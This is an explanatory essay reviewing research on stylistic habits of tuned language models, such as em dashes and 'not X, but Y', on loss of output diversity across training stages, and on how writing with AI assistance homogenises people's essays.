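Many readers now take the em dash, or long dash, as a sign of AI writing, and there are several competing explanations for why chatbots overuse it. The blogger Sean Goedecke suggested that models picked it up from digitised nineteenth-century books, which used it heavily. Raters may also see it as educated and reward it. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that it comes from Markdown, the plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type used on GitHub and much of the technical web. Dashes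 in Markdown often separate two parts of a document. On this theory, a model told to write plain prose gives up headings and lists but may keep the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation.

Freeburg, an independent researcher, asked twelve tuned models for essays on everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to avoid Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all headings, lists and bold type. Its effect on em dashes varied enormously:

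| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | When told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so some writers use more than any of these chatbots. GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words in a follow-up that banned them.

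These measurements count against any explanation from training data alone, whether the data is old books or Markdown. If developers start from similar web text, as Freeburg assumes, the data can't explain why one model uses ten em dashes where another uses none. Developers keep their data private, so this assumption may be wrong. The Markdown theory also doesn't easily explain why Claude Opus 4.6 dropped almost all its em dashes after an instruction that didn't mention them.

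Freeburg's claim that RLHF amplifies the em dash habit is conjecture. The study has no ratings, reward models or preference data, and Freeburg uses "RLHF" as shorthand for everything developers do after base training. In the study's one comparison of a model before and after tuning, em dashes became less frequent. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four in about 8,200 words, and the tuned version wrote none in about 9,200. Four em dashes are weak evidence. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to test, since it can explain a high rate as amplification and a low rate as suppression.

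Developers can also adjust such habits on purpose. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that ChatGPT's em dash frequency had changed in response to user preference. GPT-5.4's low rate of em dashes may reflect a similar, later decision.

### "Not X, but Y"

The evidence is fuller for one construction, and comes from preference data, reward models and successive stages of training. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which is useful for correcting a misconception but odd when nobody believed X. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did in a reference collection of human texts. Of 307 uses by the models, 52.8% were grammatical but unnecessary, compared with 33.3% of only 33 uses by people.

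The researchers then followed five families of open models through training. The construction became more common in all five during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It rose again after direct preference optimisation (DPO) in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the two families with a published DPO version. In their preference data, winning answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely to contain it than losing answers. Three of five reward models also scored "not X, but Y" higher than a reordered "Y, not X" in most cases, even where the correction was unnecessary. One had a weaker preference, and the fifth scored the reordered version higher.

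We would expect this if preference tuning spread the construction, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already increased its use. That undercuts the assumption that instruction tuning is harmless, at least for this construction. A larger difficulty is that ten of the twelve open models, including versions from different stages of training, used the construction less than people did. The training record therefore comes mostly from models without the problem, because companies don't publish such records for the commercial models that overuse the construction.

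The English version is still common in the newest models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites an industry study by Druck and colleagues, who compared articles by nine recent models with human web articles from before ChatGPT. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, used corrective phrases such as "not just" and "rather than" at roughly 12 times the human rate.

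### How much can be assigned to ratings

Most of the shift in vocabulary and grammar seems to arise after base training, but no study has measured how much of it comes from human ratings. If the 52.4% preference were real, it would multiply the odds of the word-heavy abstract by about 2.6, according to a rough calculation from the idealised formula for RLHF with $\beta=0.1$. "Nuanced" became about 84 times as frequent. To produce that increase at the same $\beta$, raters would have to choose the version with the word about 61% of the time, and Juzek and Ward's participants leaned the other way. Ratings could therefore plausibly double the use of a mildly favoured word, but the most extreme increases would need a stronger preference, a much weaker penalty (a lower $\beta$) or another cause.

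Copying between models is one possible explanation. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing and found that "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the models. Separate groups of raters would be unlikely to produce that much agreement on their own. Models that learn from similar text, or from each other's answers, could easily come to overuse the same word, though the habit might still have started with the ratings used to train an older model.

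Preference tuning doesn't always involve a judgement about which answer is better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of the pairs used to tune Olmo 3. In each pair, a large Qwen model wrote the answer labelled as better, and a much smaller one wrote the answer labelled as worse. If the larger model writes "underscore" more often, direct preference optimization (DPO) can teach Olmo 3 to use the word more, even though nobody preferred it.

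Peng and colleagues propose an experiment that could show whether preference data changes how often models use the construction they studied. Researchers would start several training runs from the same SFT model, edit only the preference pairs that contain the construction, and compare how often the tuned models use it. The same design would work for "nuanced", with human raters choosing between sentences that are identical except for that word.

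## Why tuned models give less varied text

A tuned model usually gives a narrower range of answers to the same request than its base model does, which researchers call diversity collapse or mode collapse. Chatbots repeat plots, jokes and metaphors as well as words. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a chatbot several times for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three stories they print, a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold.

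### A taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues blame the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that text which is easy to process strikes them as more truthful. Raters may therefore favour the more predictable of two equally good answers, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by its probability under the base model, and write the reward as

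$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. In the exact solution for RLHF, the starting probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The bias contributes $\exp\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$, which is just $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, so the tuned model becomes

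$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels and only the power remains. Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent larger than 1, which favours the answers that were already common.

Suppose a model is asked for a metaphor for time and answers with a river in 50% of cases, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 20%, and that all three are equally good. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives new shares of 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. The weaver's share falls by almost half, even if no rater thinks it is a bad metaphor.

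To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and calculated each answer's probability under two large base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65. Being one standard deviation more typical than the other answer multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47.

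The formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log probability per token, so their estimate of $\alpha=0.57$ can't be put into the formula directly. Doing so with $\beta=0.1$ would give an exponent of 6.7 and raise the river's share of the answers from 50% to 96.6%. If every answer were 100 tokens long, the same bias would give an exponent of $1+0.57/(0.1\times100)$, or about 1.06, and the river's share would rise only to 51%. The ratings are therefore evidence that raters prefer familiar text, but the measured preference looks too weak to cause a collapse in long answers through this mechanism alone.

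The estimate may also partly reflect real differences in quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and a base model gives a garbled sentence low probability, while readers find it unhelpful. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in four other preference collections, where the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They didn't control for correctness in these four collections, and models supplied all or most of the labels in two of them, UltraFeedback and Skywork.

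### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, blame the training goal instead. They want a model to write each answer as often as raters prefer it, and they argue that RLHF would miss this target even with a reward model that represented the raters perfectly. Without a KL penalty, a model that maximised its reward would always write an answer that 51% of raters preferred and never the one that 49% preferred. The penalty prevents this by pulling the model towards its starting probabilities, but those may have little to do with what raters want. For two answers and $\beta=1$, the result is

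$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y_1)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,p_{\text{raters}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,p_{\text{raters}}(y_1)+p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\,p_{\text{raters}}(y_2)}$$

If the starting model writes $y_1$ 99% of the time and 70% of raters prefer $y_2$, tuning lowers the odds of $y_1$ from 99:1 to about 42:1, so the tuned model still writes $y_1$ almost 98% of the time. If the starting model never wrote $y_2$, the tuned model would never write it either, however many raters preferred it. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

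They tested for it by drawing two random answers to each request from Llama 2 7B. The starting model's probabilities for the pair were usually close to 0% and 100%, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one. That weakens the link to lost opinions, because a model can express the same view in many ways, so a particular long answer can be extremely improbable even when its view is common.

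Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to raters' taste, so on their account a more accurate reward model would not help. The problem Xiao and colleagues describe arises even if raters have no such taste, but it is mainly a failure to correct an imbalance that existed before tuning. If raters are indifferent between all the answers, Xiao and colleagues' formula returns the starting model unchanged. The output becomes less varied than before only when answers differ in reward and a small $\beta$ magnifies the difference, as in the earlier example where a 60% preference for polish produced 96% polished text.

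The two accounts also interact. Typicality bias sharpens the output because the starting probability counts twice, through the penalty and through the raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading probability across answers, so that the starting probability counts only through the raters' preferences. With $\alpha=0.57$ for whole answers, the river, thief and weaver would get about 43%, 32% and 25%, which is more even than before tuning.

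The first version of this method made one small model write near-gibberish, because its training objective also favored spreading probability over meaningless text. A second version restricted the change to answers that were plausible under the starting model. In Llama 2 7B, it reduced the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model by about 29%, from 2.23 to 1.57 on Xiao and colleagues' measure.

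### Which stage of training removes the variety

Both explanations concern preference tuning, and early studies supported that focus. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did. In 2024 Sonia Murthy and colleagues reported that aligned models generally showed less conceptual diversity than versions that had only been instruction-tuned, and that no model matched the diversity of people. Later studies disagreed about which training stage reduces diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites one study that traced a loss of variety in stories to direct preference optimization (DPO) and another that traced a loss of variety in reasoning to SFT.

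That paper followed 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through their training and had each write 16 answers per request on 15 tasks. It measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of the answers to a request. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Zhang and colleagues used a similar measure for poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The table gives each loss as a share of the base model's variety.

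| Model and tasks | Lost at SFT | Lost at DPO | Final reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 62% | 4% | 4% regained | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 38% | 23% | 5% lost | 34% |
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 54% | 22% | – | 24% after DPO |

Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version, went through the same kinds of training with different data. Think's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples came from only two other models, and SFT removed most of the variety in its output. Instruct's SFT started from the already narrowed Think model, and examples from a wider range of sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. So SFT can make a model's output more varied as well as less varied.

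This helps explain the disagreement. DPO had little variety left to remove from Think and much more to remove from Instruct, so a researcher who tested only one of them could reach either conclusion about DPO, depending on the model. The main cause also differed between the two OLMo-2 models described earlier, so there is no reason to expect one answer for all models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO removed it.

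Typicality bias does not easily explain the Tülu 3 figures, although they come from the paper that proposed it. The poems lost more than half of their variety during SFT, before the model was trained on any preference pairs. DPO then removed about half of what remained. A bias in Tülu 3's preference data could explain the second drop but not the first, unless the SFT examples carried over the same bias from an older tuned model. The Olmo 3 results are even weaker evidence about human taste, because its preference pairs relied on models rather than human raters.

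Training data can also give a model a specific habit, even if nobody preferred it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe how Hamilton and Mimno traced recurring stories involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. When *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* counted only correct solutions to a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the apparent loss remained, because most of the base model's variety came from its mistakes. With the same filter, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions. Stories have no correct answer to filter by, but GPT-4.1 mini, acting as a judge, chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Versions of Olmo 3 that skipped SFT and DPO kept nearly all of the base model's variety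 in stories, but the judge did not rate their stories as better than the base model's.

On the paper's scales, the variety of wording in Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Because the words differ in each version, a reader could easily miss that the plot is the same.

### Similar answers from different companies

Switching to another company's assistant may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They also found that the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to a request typically came from about eight different models.

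Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, and there were many rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but if anything it understated how concentrated the answers were on one idea. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this example makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

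Schaeffer and colleagues also make a more general objection, to the baseline used for comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and its baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Some convergence remains, though much less than the first comparison implied.

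Neither comparison includes human writers, who might choose the river nearly as often because it has been a metaphor for time since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to test this, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Like the words that most chatbots overuse, the shared answers could come from similar training data or copying as well as from raters' taste.

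### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that any user can try, called verbalized sampling. A user might ask the model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. For a single joke, that response is the most typical joke, but for a set of jokes with probabilities, it should resemble the range that the base model learned. To test this, they asked models to name US states. Ordinary requests kept producing a few states such as California and Texas, while the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave with verbalized sampling came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

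In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary requests did, by the embedding measure. With Tülu 3, it kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with 24% for ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and included a plain request for a list:

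| Task | One at a time | Plain list | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, the probabilities seemed to matter more.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no general advantage over simply asking for many answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers each, a plain request to list all the answers scored 92.4% for coverage with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. Adding probabilities to that request changed the scores to 93.8% and 87.2%. The original verbalized sampling prompt scored 89.3% and 77.6%. These results count against the claim that the probabilities are the key to the method, but they don't overturn the human ratings, because listing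 facts is a different task from writing poems.

Even rewording the prompt can help. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled. But *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts and sampling were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code.

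Banning a cliché tends to produce another one. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and counted how often two characters shared a name. When they banned the usual names, the models overused other names instead, and fewer than half as many of the names belonged to real people. It worked much better to have the model write the story with placeholders, propose several sets of names with probabilities, and draw one set at random, which reduced repetition by 89% on average. Keeping a running count of used names and avoiding the frequent ones brought the reduction to 95%.

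The random draw matters because, if people do prefer familiar text, many who ask for five openings to a speech and choose one themselves will choose the opening they would have got anyway. The method also takes more time and computation than a single answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that the standard version lowered quality, though less in larger models.

### Training for variety

A developer can instead reward variety during training, but the model may then earn the reward with answers that are merely strange, such as a reply in the wrong language. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method meant to prevent this. For each request, the model writes six answers, each under a different instruction such as "You are role 3". A reward model scores their quality, and an answer earns a bonus for variety only if its score passes a threshold based on how well the untuned starting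 model could answer the same request. The bonus depends on how much the answer differs from the most similar of the other five, so one outlier can't earn it for the whole group. Separate penalties discourage excessive length and the wrong language.

The researchers applied this method to Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, up from about 18 before training. On a set of open-ended requests, its variety score was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO, an earlier method that applies DPO to answers chosen for being both unusual and good. Its average score on general tests was also 10.3 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

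Both the bonus and the variety score use distances between embeddings, so the score partly measures what the method trained the model to do. The quality threshold also depends on a reward model. If that model rates unfamiliar text as poor, the answers that the method is supposed to encourage will not get the bonus. The variety appears only when the request includes the role instructions, so a product would have to add them for users who ask for a single paragraph.

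More varied output may still not suit the person who asked for it. A woman who wants help with an apology may get five different versions, none of which sounds like her. If she only wants a misspelled name corrected, the most faithful model would return the same text every time. An assistant could give each of a thousand users a different metaphor for time, which would make their writing less alike but still replace the metaphors they would have written themselves. Researchers have to compare what people write with and without a model to detect this replacement, and an assistant would need to know something about each writer's taste to prevent it.

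## Essays written with a model at hand

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared essays that people wrote alone with essays they wrote using a base model (GPT-3) or a tuned one (InstructGPT). They hired 38 American freelancers with experience of writing or copyediting. In each session, a freelancer wrote three essays of about 300 words, one in each condition and in random order, on different questions, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. Each freelancer completed one to three sessions, and together they wrote 100 essays per condition, ten on each of ten questions.

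GPT-3 was OpenAI's original base model, davinci, and "InstructGPT" was text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When writers pressed the Tab key, the editor offered five short continuations of their text. They could not give either model instructions. They had to request suggestions at least five times per essay, but could edit or ignore them. The editor logged every keystroke, so the researchers knew whether the person or the model had written each character.

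People used GPT-3 and InstructGPT about equally. They asked for suggestions roughly nine times per essay and accepted one about 70% of the time. GPT-3 supplied 35.6% of the final text and InstructGPT 32.5%, so heavier use of InstructGPT can't explain any extra similarity among the essays written with it.

### How similar the essays became

Padmakumar and He scored each essay $d$ by its average similarity to the other essays on the same question $t$ in the same condition:

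$$\mathrm{hom}(d\mid t)=\frac{1}{|D_t|-1}\sum_{d'\in D_t\setminus d}\mathrm{sim}(d,d')$$

$D_t$ is the set of ten essays, so each score averages nine comparisons. The researchers measured similarity with Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and with BertScore, which compares embeddings of the words. They also had GPT-3.5 summarise each essay as a list of about seven key points, and compared the lists.

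| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of essays, Rouge-L | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| Similarity of essays, BertScore | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.632 |
| Similarity of key points, Rouge-L | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Similarity of key points, BertScore | 0.631 | 0.628 | 0.644 |
| Unique key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Unique five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

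Essays written with InstructGPT were more similar to one another than solo essays were, by about 8% on Rouge-L and 2% to 5% on BertScore. GPT-3 made no significant difference overall. At the threshold used in the table, the share of key points that repeated another point roughly doubled, from 5.9% to 12.3%, but these figures depend on how alike two points must be to count as one.

The significance tests for the similarity scores provide weaker evidence than they appear to, because they treat the scores as independent. Each comparison between two essays counts towards both essays' scores, so one unusual essay shifts all ten scores. When Padmakumar and He applied the same test to individual questions, using Rouge-L on the key points, the scores for essays written with GPT-3 differed significantly from those for solo essays on five of the ten questions, even though the overall averages were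 close. Their test for unique key points is sounder because it shuffles whole essays between conditions. With this test, they also found significantly less variety with InstructGPT than in either of the other conditions.

Some of the extra similarity may come from repeating the question. The phrase "selfish to pursue risky sports", which comes from one of the prompts, appeared 11 times in the InstructGPT essays and was among their most common five-word phrases. The most common phrases in solo essays were more often generic, such as "but on the other hand". Two writers can restate a question in the same words and still answer it differently, and the summaries may carry over the shared wording. Counting the distinct arguments could show how much of the loss of variety was in the ideas.

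Tuning doesn't seem to explain every kind of sameness. The tuned and untuned models reduced the number of different grammatical patterns in the essays by similar amounts. Padmakumar and He also rated ten essays from each condition for relevance, grammar and depth and found no clear differences, but a sample that small could only reveal large ones.

### Whose text was responsible

InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied than GPT-3's to begin with. The five continuations it offered at a time had an average Rouge-L similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3, even though the researchers had chosen settings to encourage variety.

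They then used the keystroke log to separate the model's text from the writer's. Whichever model people used, the phrases they typed themselves were about as repetitive as those in solo essays. The extra repetition was in the text InstructGPT supplied.

The researchers matched each key point to the sentence closest to it, then credited the point to the person or the model, whichever had written more than half of that sentence. For example, one point in an essay about screen time in the pandemic was that the issue was "an everyone problem", and the log showed that InstructGPT had written most of that sentence. Points credited to InstructGPT were more alike from essay to essay than points credited to GPT-3. People's own points were about equally alike whichever model they used.

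Padmakumar and He conclude that the assistance did not affect writers' word choice or arguments, but their evidence is better for word choice. They compared people's own arguments only between the two models, not with unassisted essays, because the points a person contributes to a co-written essay are a subset of what she would have argued alone. Both models might therefore have changed what people argued without the comparison showing it. If a writer accepts a claim from the model and defends it in her own words, the defence also counts as her own argument. Each essay took about 15 minutes, so the study does not show whether people start to imitate an assistant after months of use.

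### Why the comparison doesn't isolate human feedback

This is probably the closest published test of whether tuning a model changes what people write with it. The same group of people answered the same questions in the same editor and took similar amounts of text from a base model and a tuned one. Most studies of diversity collapse examine only what a model writes by itself.

However, the two models differ in more than RLHF. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI started with code-davinci-002, a newer model for writing code, used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to turn it into text-davinci-002, and then used RLHF to produce text-davinci-003. The original GPT-3 had gone through none of these steps. The loss of variety could therefore come from the newer base model, from SFT or from RLHF. In the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models described earlier,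 SFT removed more variety than preference tuning did.

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 would have come closer to isolating RLHF, but ratings had shaped both. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by the data company Scale AI, explains that OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 partly on outputs that had received high scores. The comparison would therefore show what reinforcement learning added, but not what the ratings had already contributed through supervised fine-tuning.

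Later experiments on homogenisation have often varied something other than the model's training. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas, but the ideas were more alike across the group. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares people writing with no AI, with one general assistant and with two assistants in different roles. These designs can show whether assistance makes people's ideas more alike, but not which stage of training causes this.

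### An essay on money and happiness

Padmakumar and He's writers could only accept short continuations, but people now often ask a chatbot for whole paragraphs. Abdulhai and colleagues allowed this in an experiment with 100 native English speakers in the United States. They asked each person to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" and randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in a chat window.

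The 55 participants could use the model however they liked. Twenty-eight used it lightly, for information or feedback, or did not use it to write at all. The other 27 relied on it for much of their text. Participants counted as light users if they estimated that the model had written less than 40% of their essay and the chat record supported that estimate. Abdulhai and colleagues defined these groups after a pilot with eight people and before analysing the results.

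Heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than essays by people who wrote alone. Combined with the published test statistic, this suggests that roughly 42% of the solo essays and 71% of the heavy users' essays were neutral. Heavy users' essays also had about half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Heavy users cited statistics and experts more often, while people writing alone relied more on personal experience.

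In the paper's appendix, both sample essays from heavy users cite the same 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton and say that happiness levels off at an income of about $75,000. One person writing alone instead quotes Jim Carrey's wish that everyone could be rich, so that they would see it isn't the answer.

On a t-SNE map of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays form a small cluster apart from the solo ones, while the light users' essays are mixed in with the solo ones. t-SNE can exaggerate gaps between groups, but the pattern fits Padmakumar and He's finding that essays become more alike mainly through the text the model supplies.

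### Did the model make the essays neutral?

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged whether each essay was for, against or neutral. Neutral and conditional answers are hard to tell apart on this question. One person writing alone argued that money brings happiness when it pays for food, housing or medical care, but not when it pays for status. A judge could call this a qualified yes or neutral. If GPT-4o treats a measured tone as neutral, it may also overcount neutral essays among the heavy users. Human readers who didn't know which essays had involved a model could check its labels on a sample.

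The paper gives two p-values for the result, $p<0.036$ in the text and $p=0.017$ beside the chart. The second matches the published test statistic. Both are below the usual 0.05 threshold, so the discrepancy matters less than who was in the groups.

Abdulhai and colleagues randomised access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. The heavy users may already have had weaker opinions about money or less confidence in their writing. The paper cites a survey by Irene Picton and colleagues in which students who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale, while those who enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking. The control group must have included people who would have relied heavily on a model if given one, and comparing only the heavy users with the control group doesn't account for them.

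Comparing all 55 people who had access to a model with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues instead compare the heavy users with the controls, but their published statistics allow a rough estimate of the full comparison. They report that light users rated their essays much as the controls did. The table is based on the assumption that light users gave the same ratings as the controls and wrote neutral essays equally often.

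| Outcome | Heavy users compared with controls | All 55 compared with controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| In the writer's own voice | 1.4 standard deviations lower | 0.7 lower (0.3 to 1.1 lower) |
| Creativity | 0.5 standard deviations lower | 0.25 lower (0.65 lower to 0.15 higher) |
| Neutral essays | 29 points more | 14 points more (5 fewer to 34 more) |

The loss of voice would probably still appear in the fairer comparison. The other two results might not, because 100 people are too few to detect an effect that occurs in only half of the assisted group. The model may still have affected neutrality, and the researchers could settle much of the question by publishing the comparison from their own data.

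Even a reliable increase in neutral essays wouldn't show that the essays expressed views their writers didn't hold. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the essays failed to convey users' actual opinions, but their questionnaire before the task covered AI and writing habits, not money and happiness. They can therefore compare the essays with what other people wrote alone, but not with what each writer thought.

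In one sample that the paper labels neutral, the model produced the thesis the writer had requested, that people need money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. But she had first asked it for ideas, and its list included the idea that money matters less once basic needs are met. She may have believed this already or picked it up from the list. Asking people for their opinion before they used the model would have distinguished these two possibilities.

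*How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language* reports the same loss of creativity and voice in a study of 50 users. It appears to be another version of the same research, so it doesn't count as an independent replication.

### Satisfaction without voice

Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet their satisfaction with the essays was not significantly different, statistically, from that of people who had written alone. On the project's website, Abdulhai and colleagues call this a "paradox of preferences". With groups of 45 and 27, the study would miss a real drop in satisfaction of half a standard deviation nearly half the time. Still, any loss of satisfaction was probably much smaller than the loss of voice.

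The paper attributes some of the appeal of AI writing to ease, but heavy users did not report significantly less struggle or less trouble organising their thoughts. This comparison may hide a benefit, because heavy users chose to rely on the model. If they did so because they find writing hard, the model may have made it as easy and satisfying for them as it is for more confident writers.

The gap matters for training because a reward model learns only from raters' judgements. Suppose a developer collects ratings of overall satisfaction, and a draft in the writer's voice earns the same rating as one in the model's usual style. The two drafts then have the same reward, and in the exact solution for RLHF their relative odds are the same as before tuning. The ratings would make the model neither less nor more likely to keep the writer's voice. If raters also slightly preferred polished prose,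 tuning could magnify that preference and remove the writer's voice as a side effect.

The ratings used in training also differ from the ones in this study. Abdulhai and colleagues asked separate groups of people how satisfied they were with one essay each. Preference data usually comes from side-by-side comparisons, and a writer who saw her own version next to the model's might well choose her own. Paid raters are less able to notice the loss of a writer's voice, since they mostly judge answers to other people's requests and the voice isn't theirs.

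Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be responsible for what they observed, but their participants used only GPT-4o-mini. Its neutral, impersonal prose could also come from supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's other training, or the way participants phrased their requests. Researchers could test this better by randomly assigning people to a version of Tülu 3 or OLMo from just before or just after preference tuning. They could ask for participants' opinions first, and afterwards ask separately whether they liked the essay and whether it sounded like them.

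## Autocomplete that carries a culture or an opinion

An email program that suggests the next few words gives a writer less control than a chat window does, because she can't tell the model what she wants and can only accept the suggestion, edit it or keep typing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested how such suggestions affected 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. They randomly assigned some people from each group to write with suggestions from GPT-4o.

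Participants wrote at least 50 words in English for each of four tasks. Three were about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. When they paused, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in grey, which they could accept by pressing Tab. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans received these suggestions.

The researchers did not instruct GPT-4o to suggest American content. In an earlier trial, it defaulted to Western suggestions with or without that instruction, and switched to Indian ones when the writer's own text gave an Indian context. During the experiment, the first food it suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

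### How far the Indian essays moved

Agarwal and colleagues compared every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic, using embeddings. They also trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country from the essay. With suggestions, the two groups' essays were more alike and the classifier made more mistakes:

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
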